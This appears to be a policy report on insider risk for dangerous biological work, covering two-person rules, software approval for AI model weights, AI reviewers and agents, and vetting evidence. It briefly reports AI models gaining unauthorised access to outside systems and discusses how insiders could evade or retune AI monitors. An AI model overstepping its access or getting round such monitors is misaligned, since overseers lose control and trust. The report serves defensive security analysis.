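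Laboratories also have to keep recordings long enough for investigators to use them. The directors said laboratories could typically store images indefinitely, but the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that laboratories kept them for a few weeks to a year. The FBI took years to settle on Ivins, and many laboratories would have erased the relevant footage by then.

The National Research Council reported that the Defense Science Board found neither video monitoring nor the two-person rule effective as laboratories then practised them. The Board thought the two-person rule had too many disadvantages to be standard, and recommended improving the cameras.

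Cost was less of an obstacle to video than to additional staff. Both Ebright and Debra Sharpe, who ran compliance and security at the Southern Research Institute, told Katsnelson that cameras were fairly cheap to install and could achieve a lot. Ebright said few laboratories at the lower level had them in work areas. Gigi Kwik Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher then at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center, warned that surveillance may drive away the best scientists, so institutions should first make sure it works. Her warning also applies to human observers, probably more strongly.

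### What US laboratories must do

The select agent rules do not impose a general two-person rule, even for Tier 1 agents. The alarms they require are for empty rooms, so they are no safeguard against an approved scientist working alone. The Tier 1 rules also require laboratories to restrict entry outside normal hours to people whom the responsible official has specifically approved. The official therefore has to consider whether a person needs to be there after hours, but that person can still work alone.

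Laboratories can therefore choose, and the well-known ones have made different choices. In 2008 the Southern Research Institute had guards around the clock, cameras in its work areas and a two-person rule. It had reviewed its security after mistakenly sending live anthrax to a children's hospital research institute in California in 2004. Galveston relied on cameras and opposed a mandatory two-person rule. Sharpe had one of the strictest regimes of the time, but she still told Katsnelson that anyone who wanted to could take a select agent out of a laboratory at the lower level.

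In 2009, the National Research Council recommended that a person working in a laboratory be in direct communication with someone who can carry out a rescue, where a risk assessment calls for it. The committee called this a safety measure with only indirect benefits for security. For security, it preferred to control entry with electronic identity cards and keep records of who came and went. Those records would show how long a scientist had been alone in the laboratory, but not what the scientist did there.

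### How pairs fail

Around the end of 2022, two employees at Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles and dismantles US nuclear weapons, entered a cell to check its emergency lights. The lights weren't working, so they left to arrange a repair. One put his lock on the door, but the other began talking to a supervisor about the repair and forgot to add a second lock. Repair staff found the door with a single lock about two hours later (Berg, 2023, *Pantex Plant Activity Report for Week Ending January 6, 2023*). The contractor confirmed that nobody had entered in the meantime, but classed the lapse as a violation because the cell held material that needed two-person control.

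Nothing suggests bad intent. The employee had probably locked such doors many times without incident, and this time somebody distracted him. His colleague had done his own part but apparently didn't check that the second lock was on. Pantex had other lapses around this time. Berg and Sautman (2022) reported a loss of two-person control during a delivery of weapon components in *Pantex Plant Activity Report for Week Ending September 16, 2022*. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, the federal body that employs these inspectors, also described two technicians who left a cell unsecured and lost sight of each other, though the cell turned out to contain nothing of concern.

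The political scientist Scott Sagan offers a general explanation for such failures in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). Writing about the rush to add guards at US nuclear sites after the attacks of September 2001, he warned that more protection can backfire. Engineers add spare parts on the assumption that the parts fail independently, but people who watch one another may each relax because the other is there. They can also share a weakness that makes them fail together. An organisation that feels better protected may also take more risks.

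A second person adds less protection if each person relaxes because the other is there. Suppose that one person working alone notices 75 per cent of errors. Two equally alert and fully independent people would both miss one error in 16, so together they would notice about 94 per cent. In a model that Sagan used as an illustration, each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Each member of a pair would then notice 60 per cent of errors, and together they would notice 84 per cent. If having a partner lowered each person's rate to 50 per cent, the pair would do no better than one person alone, and at any lower rate the pair would do worse.

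These percentages are assumptions. In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn (2004) replied that there was no public data on how strong the effects are. Bunn also changed the model slightly, so that each new guard cuts the others' effectiveness by 15 per cent of its current level instead of 15 points. With that change, the whole force becomes considerably more effective than it ever does in Sagan's version. Psychologists have since tested in the laboratory whether people slacken when they work in a team. In the two experiments in *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), participants cross-checked an automated system either alone or with a partner. According to the paper's subtitle, four eyes see no more than two "if everyone turns a blind eye".

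Sagan's argument counts more against the rule as a check on honest mistakes than as a check on insiders. An insider will not report himself, so the rule depends on his partner noticing what he does. A distracted partner who would notice only half of all wrong acts is poor protection, but still better than letting the insider work alone. The greater danger is probably that managers who trust the rule could vet people less carefully or give more of them access.

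Two people on the same shift also tend to get tired at the same time. *ICBM Procedural Violation*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes an incident at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota in which members of a missile crew fell asleep when they should have been watching a container of missile codes. Other layers of protection held, as the container stayed locked and security forces controlled access to the site. The codes were also already out of date.

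Collusion defeats the two-person rule. If one certified person in 1,000 were willing to misuse access, and supervisors paired people at random, both members would be willing in only about one pair in a million. Real pairs are less random, because colleagues become friends and one may recruit or threaten the other. Changing partners often and at short notice should help, because a conspirator then can't count on working with an ally. Larger teams also help, and Bunn mentions that Russia's nuclear weapons guards use a three-man rule.

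Two people are much more likely to agree to break a minor rule than to commit sabotage. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Leaving the Door Open to More Scrutiny* reports that in April and May 2013, launch officers at two bases deliberately left the blast door of their control centre open while one of the two crew members slept. The Air Force punished both the commander and the deputy in each case. Both crews seem to have acted only for convenience, but two people who have hidden a minor violation for each other may find it harder to report a serious one.

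Deference is harder to document, because a junior person who stays silent leaves no record. The same report by Berg has a possible example. Technicians at Pantex paused their work so that visiting specialists from the weapon's design agency could look at a defect. The visitors were not certified to work on the explosive, but they touched it with a small stick they got from the technicians and held a personal magnifier up to it. A federal representative questioned whether this was allowed. The contractor later concluded that nobody had analysed the magnifier for safety and that the visitors had no explicit written approval to touch the weapon. The technicians may have thought it was permitted, but correcting the people who designed the weapon would also have been awkward.

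In a university laboratory, the second person may be a doctoral student whose career depends on the scientist at the bench. The student could well know enough to recognise a wrong act and still not dare to object. The nuclear rules address this by making both people responsible for the operation and requiring either one to intervene. A laboratory could go further by choosing the second person from another research group, although that person might understand less of the work.

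Organisations could test how well their pairs perform. Bunn proposed using mock attacks, designed by people outside the guard force, to measure how the force's size affects its performance. In a similar test of the two-person rule, one partner would deliberately take a harmless but forbidden action, and the organisation would record whether the other noticed and whether they spoke up.

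## Two-person approval for actions on a biological model

Under two-person approval, an AI company's computers block certain commands until a second authorised person agrees. A company can do this even though it can't put a colleague beside every engineer. The method is more like the Air Force's two padlocks than a partner watching from six feet away. It suits a few rare and dangerous actions, but everyday use of a biological model involves far too many queries to check.

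### How software enforces the rule

Suppose an engineer, Maria, needs to copy the weights of a biological model to a new group of servers. Her login alone can't open the file. She submits a request that names the file, the destination, the reason and how long she needs access. The system passes it to a second person, David, who proves his identity with his own login and physical security key. If he agrees, the system gives Maria permission to copy that file to that destination, and withdraws it when the time runs out.

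Anthropic described such a system in May 2025. An employee who needs access to model weights must authenticate with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second party's authorisation at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically.

How much protection this gives depends on what David sees. Maria might write "routine migration" when her command sends the file to a private storage account. David can spot the destination if the system shows him the command as well as her description. It is safer still if the system runs the approved command itself. If approval instead gives Maria access to the file for an hour, she is alone with it for that time, which the nuclear rule would not allow.

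Neither of the two people should be able to alter the record. The system can send each entry to a separate machine, run by another team, that accepts additions but not edits. Each entry can also contain a short fingerprint calculated from the one before it, so an entry that is changed later will no longer match the fingerprint in the next one.

An administrator who can invent a keyholder or switch off the approval check can act alone, so changes to the approval system should themselves require two people, as should the emergency overrides that companies keep for outages. Anthropic's 2025 account listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" as continuing work, which implies that some existed.

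If Maria and David sat at one screen instead, David could watch everything she did, ask questions and stop her halfway. But Maria's login would still work if David looked away or left the room. With software approval, the command can't run without David's approval, wherever he is, but he sees only the request and not how Maria behaves afterwards. A company might want both methods for an urgent repair, when nobody can write out the commands in advance.

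### Which actions can wait for a second person

Two-person approval works best when an action is rare, the possible harm is large and a delay would do little damage. The reviewer must also be able to tell a good request from a bad one. The frequencies below are guesses for a medium-sized developer.

| Action | How often people need it | What a reviewer can check | Is approval workable? |
|---|---|---|---|
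| Copying weights | A few times a week | File, destination and reason | Yes |
| Switching off safeguards | A few times a month | Which safeguard, for whom and for how long | Yes, with an expiry date |
| Fine-tuning on pathogen data | A few times a year | The data, and who will get the new model | Yes, if the reviewer knows the biology |
| Releasing flagged outputs | Many times a day | The output and the user's stated project | Only if the filter flags few harmless answers |
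| Ordinary queries | Thousands of times a day | Very little in the time available | No |

Machines copy weights much more often than people do, since servers load the model whenever they start. A company can't approve each of these copies, so it has to approve the automatic process once and then guard its settings. It can also give people fewer reasons to handle the weights. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) lists several candidate security projects, including a pilot in which staff would work with models only through a software interface, even for research and training, without handling raw weights. In April 2026 the company started two other projects instead.

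Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold weights, so a thief who gets past the approval step would need a long time to copy the file out. This protects large models better than small ones. At 10 megabits a second, copying out a two-terabyte file would take more than 18 days. A specialised biological model may take up only a few gigabytes, and a four-gigabyte file would take less than an hour. The owner of a small model therefore has to rely more on approval.

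A safeguard setting can affect a huge amount of use and stay in place long after people have forgotten the reason for it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* gives a sense of the possible scale. An expiry date forces someone to reconsider the setting. But approval catches only the changes that people request, so a service should also be unable to start without its filters unless two people have approved it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from August 2026, describes related controls to stop employees from accidentally running AI agents with weaker protections.

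Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new data. Teams usually plan it well ahead, so waiting a day for approval is little burden. The reviewer should approve a fingerprint of the exact dataset so that nobody can swap the files afterwards. Fine-tuning on pathogen data could also make the model more dangerous, so the same approval should settle where the new weights will go and who may use them. A small company may struggle to find a reviewer who understands the pathogens but doesn't work on the project.

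When a filter flags an answer as dangerous, the system withholds it until a second person has reviewed it. Each additional reviewer therefore adds to the number of people who know the dangerous material. Reading a summary instead would expose the reviewer to less of it, but the reviewer would have to trust whoever wrote the summary.

### Why nobody can approve every query

If 500 scientists at an organisation each send a biological model 40 queries a day, the model receives 20,000 queries. At three minutes per query, reviewing them all takes 1,000 hours a day. If each reviewer can read carefully for six hours a day, the organisation needs 167 full-time reviewers, or about one for every three scientists. Cutting each review to 30 seconds would reduce that to 28 reviewers, but they could do little more than skim.

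The rarer actions take much less total time to review. If a filter flagged one answer in 200 and each flagged answer took ten minutes to examine, three reviewers could handle the day's 100. Ten requests a week to copy weights, at 15 minutes each, would take two and a half hours.

Even an organisation that could afford 167 reviewers would get little from them. If one query in 100,000 were malicious, a reviewer who read 120 a day would see one about every three years, and few people could stay alert for that long.

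Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) has some direct evidence of this. Claude Code, the company's programming agent, usually asks the user's permission before it runs a command that the user hasn't already allowed. Anthropic found that its own employees' reviews appeared weak even against simple attempts to make a command look relevant to the task. It thought this was probably because the overwhelming majority of reviews turn up nothing malicious, so people stop being careful. Most users had also set the tool to approve code changes and simple commands automatically. Scientists checking one another's queries would probably do no better.

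### Any k of n keyholders

If only one person can approve requests, work that needs approval stops when that person goes on holiday. Under k-of-n approval, a company names n keyholders and any k of them must agree. With five keyholders and k set at two, a keyholder who makes a request counts as one of the two and needs one other to agree. If each keyholder is available 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others, at least two are available more than 99 per cent of the time. All five are available only 33 per cent of the time, so requiring all five would often hold up work.

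A company can enforce the two-person rule with software that counts approvals, or build it into the encryption of the model's weights. With secret sharing, the company splits the decryption key into n pieces, any k of which can rebuild it. For k = 2, the key can be the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each keyholder gets a different point elsewhere on that line. Any two keyholders can combine their points to find the line and the key, but a single point is compatible with every possible height, so it reveals nothing about the key. The protection ends once the pieces are combined, because the machine that rebuilds the key then has all of it.

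Suppose each of the five keyholders has an independent 0.001 chance of being malicious. Nobody knows the true probability.

- Chance of at least one malicious keyholder: 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.005
- Chance of at least two: about 10 × 0.001², or 0.00001, because five people form ten possible pairs

If any keyholder could act alone, the company would face a risk of one in 200. Requiring two reduces it to one in 100,000.

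That result depends on honest reviewers always refusing bad requests. If a malicious keyholder can deceive an honest reviewer one time in ten, one such keyholder is enough, and the risk is about 0.005 × 0.1, or 0.0005, which is 50 times the risk from two conspirators. Eliminating conspiracy would then reduce the company's total risk by only about 2 per cent, whereas halving the rate of deception would nearly halve it.

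Requiring a third person's approval might help. If two honest reviewers had to agree and each was deceived independently, the risk would fall from about 0.0005 to about 0.00005. But both would read the same request, and a false story that convinces one may well convince the other. If it always did, the risk would stay at about 0.0005. For most companies, it is probably better to show one reviewer the actual command and allow enough time for questions than to add more approvers.

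More keyholders can also make deception easier. A malicious keyholder can ask each of four colleagues in turn until one agrees. If each has a 10 per cent chance of being deceived, the chance that at least one agrees is 34 per cent, and the overall risk rises to about 0.0017. The system should therefore choose the reviewer itself and show each new reviewer any earlier refusals.

An estimate of one time in ten may not be pessimistic. RAND, a US research organisation, points out that adversaries can hide who they are and what they want, and can fit their story to an employee's own beliefs, so they can often persuade people that an improper act is legitimate. RAND also describes how an adversary may talk someone into a small breach, such as copying one file, and then threaten to report it unless the person keeps cooperating.

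An adversary who can recruit one keyholder can try to recruit a second, so the keyholders aren't fully independent. If a malicious keyholder had a one in 100 chance of having a recruited colleague among the other four, that would add about 0.00005 to the risk, which is five times the risk from independent conspirators but a tenth of the risk from deception.

### What approval cannot stop

A user who has legitimately received an output can remember it or photograph the screen. The system's record of what the user saw may help investigators later, but no approval step can remove that knowledge. Weights are far too large to memorise, so approval protects them much better than it protects outputs. RAND makes a similar distinction between weights, which a company can centralise and secure, and the know-how for building AI, which is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's expertise.

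The approver also judges a request only at the time it is made. David may have good reasons to let Maria copy a model for a real project, but she may misuse the copy a month later.

Some people gain access without requesting it. The Next Web reports that a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to obtain an access key for Anthropic's models and used it outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, the key gave access to Claude Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, without the filters that block dangerous biological answers. Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip in April 2026 and contained it within 90 minutes. A two-person rule for weights would have made no difference, because the contractors took no weights and only needed to query the model.

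### What developers have said about two-party approval

Anthropic has published the most detail. When it introduced stronger protections in May 2025, it described two-party authorisation for model weights as an established practice at other security-conscious organisations. By February 2026 it also required a second employee's approval for "other sensitive resources", and holders of privileged cloud accounts had to reauthenticate every hour. It redacted some details for public safety.

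OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) lists multi-party approval and detailed logging among the access controls for unreleased model weights. It doesn't specify how many people must approve, or whether anyone must approve a change to a safeguard.

Anthropic said in 2025 that it required additional reviews for some changes to code involving weights or security infrastructure. It also required cryptographic signatures on changes, which help show who made them. In April 2026, Anthropic said that people review code before it enters the company's shared codebases. This review covers the large majority of significant code used directly in model development and infrastructure, but only some research code. The code for an experiment that fine-tunes a biological model could plausibly go unreviewed.

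Anthropic puts "sophisticated insiders" outside the scope of its protections, and defines them as people who have lasting access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. That definition includes everyone with a reason to use the approval system. The company says that defending against such people "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". In 2025, it described the benefit of two-party control mainly as making an attacker who takes over one employee's account less likely to reach the weights. This is useful against hackers, but it does not show how well the system would stop a dishonest custodian.

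### An AI as the second person

An AI reviewer could read every request in full, without the lapses that boredom causes in people. Anthropic already uses its models to review code alongside people. In 2025 Claude helped with routine changes, especially to less sensitive files. By April 2026 a Claude model also checked proposed changes for security flaws and for mismatches between a change's intended and actual effects. A tired human reviewer could easily miss such a mismatch.

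The February risk report gives test results for a different AI supervisor, which looks for harmful actions by Claude Code. The supervisor caught 91 per cent of 187 artificial attacks, and 98 and 100 per cent in two smaller sets. Its 9 per cent miss rate on the largest set is close to the one in ten assumed above for human reviewers. But an insider might be able to practise on a copy of the AI reviewer until an attack worked, and the same attack could then work every time.

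The supervisor also raised around 10,000 alerts a week, even though it examined only part of the activity. Other models filtered and summarised the alerts, and a researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts. That is manageable for a system that checks actions afterwards, but if the supervisor had to approve actions beforehand, each alert would delay someone's work.

AI searches can miss things for more ordinary reasons too. In a September 2026 assessment, Anthropic described using AI agents to search for cybersecurity tests in which its models might have had internet access by mistake. The search led to a scan of about 141,000 transcripts but missed another set, in which staff later found a fourth incident.

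A more basic problem is that an engineer who can rewrite the AI reviewer's instructions, or replace it with a more permissive model, can approve their own requests. Changes to the reviewer therefore need approval from two people. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) reports a prototype that checks whether outputs come from a specific set of weights. This could reveal that someone had replaced the reviewer, but not that they had given it misleading instructions.

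An AI reviewer is most useful when it can refuse a request but can't approve one alone. If both an AI and a person must approve a request, the AI can't let through anything the person would have stopped, unless the person reviews it less carefully because the AI has already checked it. For copying weights and switching off safeguards, the second approver should still be human. For flagged outputs, a developer could reasonably let an AI release the clearly harmless ones and send the rest to a person.

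### Agents on a cleared user's account

A scientist with an approved account may give a week's work to an AI agent, which then uses the biological model with her permissions. The organisation has assessed her but may never have assessed the agent. In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) describe the same gap in US government rules, most of which define an insider as "a person" or as personnel. They want agencies to test agents in the setting where the agents will work, monitor them continuously and have a procedure for cutting off their access. The concern also applies to companies, and Anthropic acknowledged in April 2026 that it occasionally gave Mythos Preview relatively sensitive internal access.

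For two-person approval, an agent and the user who started it should count as one party. Otherwise a user could approve a request made by their own agent, and the record would show two names for one person's decision. If the second approver also let an agent handle approvals, perhaps no human would look at the request. Requiring the approver to touch a security key guards against this, although a touch doesn't prove that the person read the request. The agent also needs its own identity, linked to the user's, so that the record shows which of them did what.

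Deciding who answers for the agent's actions is harder. Holding the user responsible for everything is simple and gives users a reason to supervise closely, but agents sometimes do things that nobody asked for. In all four incidents that Anthropic assessed in September, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems. A scientist whose agent did something similar might have made no mistake beyond trusting it. Excusing users altogether would be worse, because any insider could then blame the agent.

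A fairer arrangement would hold the user responsible for the instructions and permissions they gave, the approver for what the request showed them, and the developer for anything the agent did beyond both. Investigators would need a record that separates the user's instructions from the agent's own steps. Anthropic is working towards part of this, and aims by 1 January 2027 to have central records of all its critical AI development and to use AI to search them for worrying behaviour by human and AI insiders.

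## What evidence there is that vetting prevents misuse

Nobody has shown whether vetting reduces the deliberate misuse of pathogens. Attacks by people with approved access are so rare that an excellent program and a useless one would usually both have none. The evidence is indirect and comes mostly from research on the accuracy of particular tests and from the histories of insiders who did harm.

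### The comparison nobody can make

The most convincing evidence would be fewer incidents among vetted people than among similar unvetted people. Ideally researchers would decide at random whom to vet, because a laboratory that checks its staff carefully probably also has better locks and managers. But no government would let unvetted people handle anthrax to test whether vetting works. US law has also required the FBI's check for everyone with access to select agents for more than 20 years, so the country has no unvetted group left to study.

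Even with a willing government, the study would be far too large. Suppose that one unvetted person in 100,000 misused their access each year and that vetting halved this rate. Researchers would need about 4.7 million person-years (one person with access for one year) in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. With 10,000 people in each group, the study would take 470 years, and about 47 people in the unvetted group would misuse their access in that time.

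Comparing the years before and after vetting began is easier but provides almost no evidence that vetting works. The anthrax letters came before the FBI's check, and the public record contains no comparable attack from a US laboratory since. But if the risk had never changed and the two periods were equally long, a single attack would still have had a 50% chance of falling in the first. The timing is even weaker evidence than that suggests, because Congress created the check in response to the attack, so the attack had to come first.

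Researchers could learn more from minor misconduct, which is common enough to count. The Federal Select Agent Program referred 14 security-related matters to the FBI in 2024. If referrals ran at that rate before a new measure, comparing three or four years of records from before and after it could show whether referrals had halved. The 2013 suitability rules offered an opportunity for such a study because they applied only to laboratories with Tier 1 agents, so other laboratories could serve as a comparison group. No one appears to have published one. Suitability programs also train people to report misconduct, so reports could rise even as misconduct fell. Nobody knows how closely minor violations track serious ones, either.

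### What a clean record allows

Laboratories reported no thefts of select agents in 2024, when about 8,900 people had approved access. Under the statistical rule of three, if n person-years pass without an incident, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95 per cent confidence.

The rule follows from a short calculation. If each person has a probability p of misusing access in a given year, independently of everyone else, the chance that n person-years pass without an incident is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit is the value of p at which such a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance of occurring:

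(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

When p is small, the left-hand side is very close to e⁻ⁿᵖ. Taking logarithms gives np ≈ 3.0, and so p ≈ 3/n.

Medical researchers use the rule when a drug trial finds no cases of a feared side effect. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that the absence of a side effect in a trial does not mean the drug never causes it. In the table below, the 2024 figure is real, and the longer records assume a steady workforce of 10,000 and no thefts.

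| Record without a theft | Person-years | Highest annual rate per person that it allows |
|---|---|---|
| 8,902 people for 1 year (2024) | 8,902 | About 1 in 3,000 |
| 10,000 people for 10 years | 100,000 | About 1 in 33,000 |
| 10,000 people for 20 years | 200,000 | About 1 in 67,000 |

At the upper limit, a workforce of any size would commit an average of three thefts over the period. Twenty years without a theft are therefore compatible with a long-run average of about one theft every seven years. That rate might be too high for a collection of anthrax and Ebola, even though it would be excellent for a warehouse.

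These limits also hold only if someone would notice every theft. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends that readers of a medical study reporting "no events" ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they followed and for how long. Laboratories' checks are not thorough, since counting tubes will not reveal the loss of a tiny sample. If laboratories noticed only one theft in four, the limit for 2024 would rise from 1 in 3,000 to about 1 in 740. The Federal Select Agent Program also received nine reports of lost material that year. One laboratory found what it had lost, and the program attributed the other eight reports to poor record-keeping. That is probably right, although a careful thief would try to make a theft look like a record-keeping error.

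A clean record puts an upper bound on how often vetted people misuse access, but it does not show how much vetting lowered that rate. Zero incidents can be strong evidence of an effect if there is a comparison group. *Estimating Relative Risk When Observing Zero Events* gives the example of a trial in which a rare harm affects no treated patients but a moderate number of untreated ones, which would clearly show that the treatment is protective. The select agent program has no unvetted group to compare with its vetted one.

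### Why most flags would be wrong

The rarity of malicious people also limits what any check can achieve. The share of people in a group who would in fact misuse access is called the base rate. Suppose that an organisation has 10,000 staff, one of whom is malicious, and a check that catches 70 per cent of malicious people and wrongly flags 5 per cent of harmless ones. On average, the results would be:

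| | Malicious | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 0.7 | 500 | About 501 |
| Passed | 0.3 | 9,499 | About 9,499 |
| Total | 1 | 9,999 | 10,000 |

The chance that a flagged person is malicious is 0.7 ÷ 500.65, or about 1 in 700. The check also fails to flag a malicious person three times in ten.

A flagged person is still about 14 times as likely to be malicious as a randomly chosen colleague, which could justify a conversation or a second look at their file, but not dismissal. For even half of flagged people to be malicious, the check would have to catch the same 70 per cent of malicious people while wrongly flagging only about one in 14,000 harmless people, and no test of character is nearly that accurate.

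One malicious person in 10,000 is an invented figure, but espionage cases give some idea of whether it is reasonable. The National Research Council (2009) cites an analysis of about 170 US citizens who spied between 1947 and 2007. It also reports that 3.2 million people held security clearances in 1993 and 2.4 million in 2009. If the cleared workforce had always been about that size and had included all the spies, roughly one person in a million would have turned to spying each year, or one in about 33,000 over a 30-year career. Some spies never get caught, so the true rate must be higher. Even so, one in 10,000 seems, if anything, a high base rate, which makes the check look more effective, and releasing a pathogen is presumably rarer than selling secrets.

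A second check on everyone the first one flags would reduce the 500 false positives to 25, if it were equally accurate and fully independent. About one in 52 of the remaining flags would be correct. However, the two checks together would catch only 49 per cent of malicious people. They also might not be independent, since someone who comes across badly in one interview may do so in the next.

False positives are a bigger problem in a small field, where rejected candidates are harder to replace. The National Research Council pointed out that few people are qualified for senior research posts with select agents, so rejecting a harmless candidate means finding a replacement, "if one even exists".

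### The polygraph, the best-studied screening test

Researchers have examined the polygraph more thoroughly than any other test for catching spies. An examiner asks questions while the machine records breathing, pulse and similar responses, then infers from those responses whether the person is lying. The Energy Department began using it on some staff at its nuclear weapons laboratories after allegations of spying at Los Alamos. It then asked for a scientific review, which the National Research Council published as *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003).

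The review's committee measured accuracy with an index that runs from 0.5 (no better than guessing) to 1 (perfect). The index can be read as the chance that a randomly chosen liar will produce a more suspicious chart than a randomly chosen truthful person. The median in 52 sets of laboratory data was 0.86, according to the National Research Council. For its main illustration, the committee imagined testing 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, with an accuracy of 0.90, which it considered better than anyone could expect in practice.

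| How examiners set the test | Spies who fail | Loyal employees who fail | Spies who pass | Share of failures who are spies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To catch most spies | 8 | 1,598 | 2 | About 1 in 200 |
| To spare loyal employees | 2 | 39 | 8 | About 1 in 20 |

Examiners can move between these two settings by changing how suspicious a chart must look before someone fails, but catching more spies means failing more innocent people. The stricter standard of proof classifies more than 99.5 per cent of people correctly but passes eight of the ten spies. If there were one spy among the 10,000 instead of ten, only about one in 2,000 people who failed under the more sensitive setting would be a spy. The check in the earlier example, with its 5 per cent false positive rate, is much better than a polygraph.

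Real screening would probably go worse than this. The committee measured accuracy using 57 studies, all of which concerned specific incidents, typically mock crimes, and only four imitated screening. Screening questions are vaguer than a question such as "did you take the file home yesterday?", so an honest person may worry about some half-forgotten lapse while answering truthfully. The committee also found evidence that truthful members of stigmatised groups may show the same responses as liars, and it worried that trained spies could learn to control their responses. It concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough for federal agencies to rely on when screening employees.

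The Energy Department eventually accepted much of this. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*, an October 2006 regulation ended polygraph screening done without a specific cause. The psychologists William Iacono and Gershon Ben-Shakhar reviewed the newer studies in 2019 and found that their quality had changed little and that the 2003 conclusions still held. Brain scans have not replaced the polygraph. The National Research Council cites a 2008 review that found too little good research to support using any single brain-measuring technology to detect lies.

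Published reviews suggest that written integrity tests, which ask about honesty, past theft and attitudes to rules, can predict ordinary misconduct at work. But the National Research Council found no research linking the scores to espionage or similar acts. It was unsure whether someone willing to steal laboratory equipment would also steal a pathogen if the buyer were obviously a terrorist. The tests might still be worth using, because someone who falsifies safety records is a hazard in a laboratory even if they would never attack anyone.

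### What researchers know about real insiders

Another approach is to study people who misused their access and look for warning signs that someone could have seen beforehand, but the sample of biological crimes is tiny. The National Research Council cites a survey by the biosecurity scholar W. Seth Carus, who confirmed several criminal or terrorist uses of agents now on the federal select agent list, including anthrax, plague and ricin. Many of his other cases involved organisms that are not on the list. In one of the clearest insider crimes, in 1996, a technician at a Dallas hospital laboratory contaminated pastries with a species of the gut bacterium *Shigella* from the laboratory's own stock, making 12 colleagues ill. *Shigella* is not a select agent, so even today's rules would not have required anyone to vet her.

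For nuclear material, Bunn and Sagan reported that insiders committed or assisted every theft whose circumstances are known. In 1992 Leonid Smirnov, an engineer at a Russian nuclear plant, took about 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium over several months, in amounts small enough to fall within the plant's normal accounting error. Nobody at the plant noticed the loss, and police found the uranium by chance when they arrested him with neighbours suspected of an unrelated theft. The known thefts are good evidence that insiders are the main danger, but there are too few of them to build a profile of the thief. Research on insiders and weapons of mass destruction is generally thin. Gustavson reports that the psychiatrist Ronald Schouten reviewed two relevant studies, from 1990 and 2008, and found that neither cited a specific nuclear case.

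Espionage has a larger sample, and it shows how quickly a profile can go out of date. In the analysis of 170 spies, money was the only motive for 47 per cent of those who began before 1980, 74 per cent of those who began in the 1980s and 7 per cent of those who began in 1990 or later. In that last group, divided loyalties had become the most common sole motive, at 57 per cent, and 58 per cent had relatives or close friends abroad. An investigator who had learned from the 1980s cases to look for debts would have been looking for the wrong thing a decade later. However, the researchers could classify the motives of only about 14 people in the most recent group, since the 7 per cent was a single person.

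Studies of sabotage and violence have looked more directly at warning signs. A 2005 study by the US Secret Service and Carnegie Mellon University used case files and interviews to examine 49 insiders who had sabotaged their employers' computer systems. About 80 per cent had done something beforehand that worried people around them. A 2018 FBI study covered 63 people who had carried out mass shootings in public places, including workplaces, between 2000 and 2013. On average, each had shown four or five kinds of worrying behaviour that others noticed. Someone had reported the behaviour to the police in 41 per cent of cases.

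These are the strongest findings in favour of watching people after they start work, but neither study had a comparison group of harmless people. After a shooting, investigators ask everyone who knew the attacker whether anything seemed odd, and the witnesses already know what happened. Nobody conducts the same interviews about an engineer who was irritable for six months and then felt better, so we can't tell from these studies how often harmless people show the same signs.

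Where figures for the general population exist, some of the signs are nearly worthless. About 30 per cent of the computer saboteurs had a previous arrest. The criminologist Robert Brame and colleagues estimated in 2012 that about 30 per cent of Americans have been arrested by the age of 23. The two figures count arrests slightly differently, but on this evidence an arrest record would barely distinguish saboteurs from anyone else. After a meeting of scientists and FBI officials, Berger, Roderick and colleagues (2014) similarly wrote in *Bridging Science and Security for Biological Research* that records checks identify only a portion of the people who could cause harm.

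Mental illness is also a poor predictor of misuse, though the evidence is more mixed. The National Research Council quotes a review that found mental illness to be no more common among imprisoned terrorists than in the general population. But Emily Corner and Paul Gill (2015) later found mental illness in about a third of 119 terrorists who had acted alone, compared with under 4 per cent of a similar number who belonged to groups. An insider may well act alone, so the higher figure is probably the relevant one. Even so, more than one American adult in five has a mental illness in any given year, and a rule that excluded them all would remove a large part of any workforce and still miss most lone attackers.

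Worrying behaviour at work is likely to be a better sign than either of these. If 80 per cent of malicious insiders show it and one in ten harmless colleagues does too, someone who shows it is about eight times as likely to be malicious as the average employee. In the imagined workforce of 10,000, that person's chance of being malicious would be roughly one in 1,250. The one-in-ten figure is a guess, and it is the one researchers most need to measure.

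### Vetted people who did harm

Other people with clearances besides Ivins have been accused of serious crimes. Edward Snowden held a top secret clearance when he copied a large number of classified documents from the National Security Agency (NSA) and gave them to journalists in 2013. Nidal Hasan, an Army psychiatrist with a secret clearance, shot and killed 13 people at Fort Hood in Texas in 2009. Aaron Alexis, a computer contractor with a secret clearance, killed 12 people at the Washington Navy Yard in 2013.

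These men passed vetting for different reasons. The people who cleared Alexis never saw his full record. He had shot out a car's tyres in Seattle in 2004, but the Navy received a report that he had "deflated" them, with no mention of a gun. Six weeks before the attack, he told police in Rhode Island that he was hearing voices. His employer withdrew his access for about two days and then restored it, without telling the Navy.

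According to a 2011 report by the Senate Homeland Security Committee, an instructor and a fellow doctor each called Hasan a "ticking time bomb", while his official evaluations praised him. The FBI had also seen messages he sent to a well-known extremist preacher. A better test at entry would have added little, because his superiors already had concerns that they needed to record and act on.

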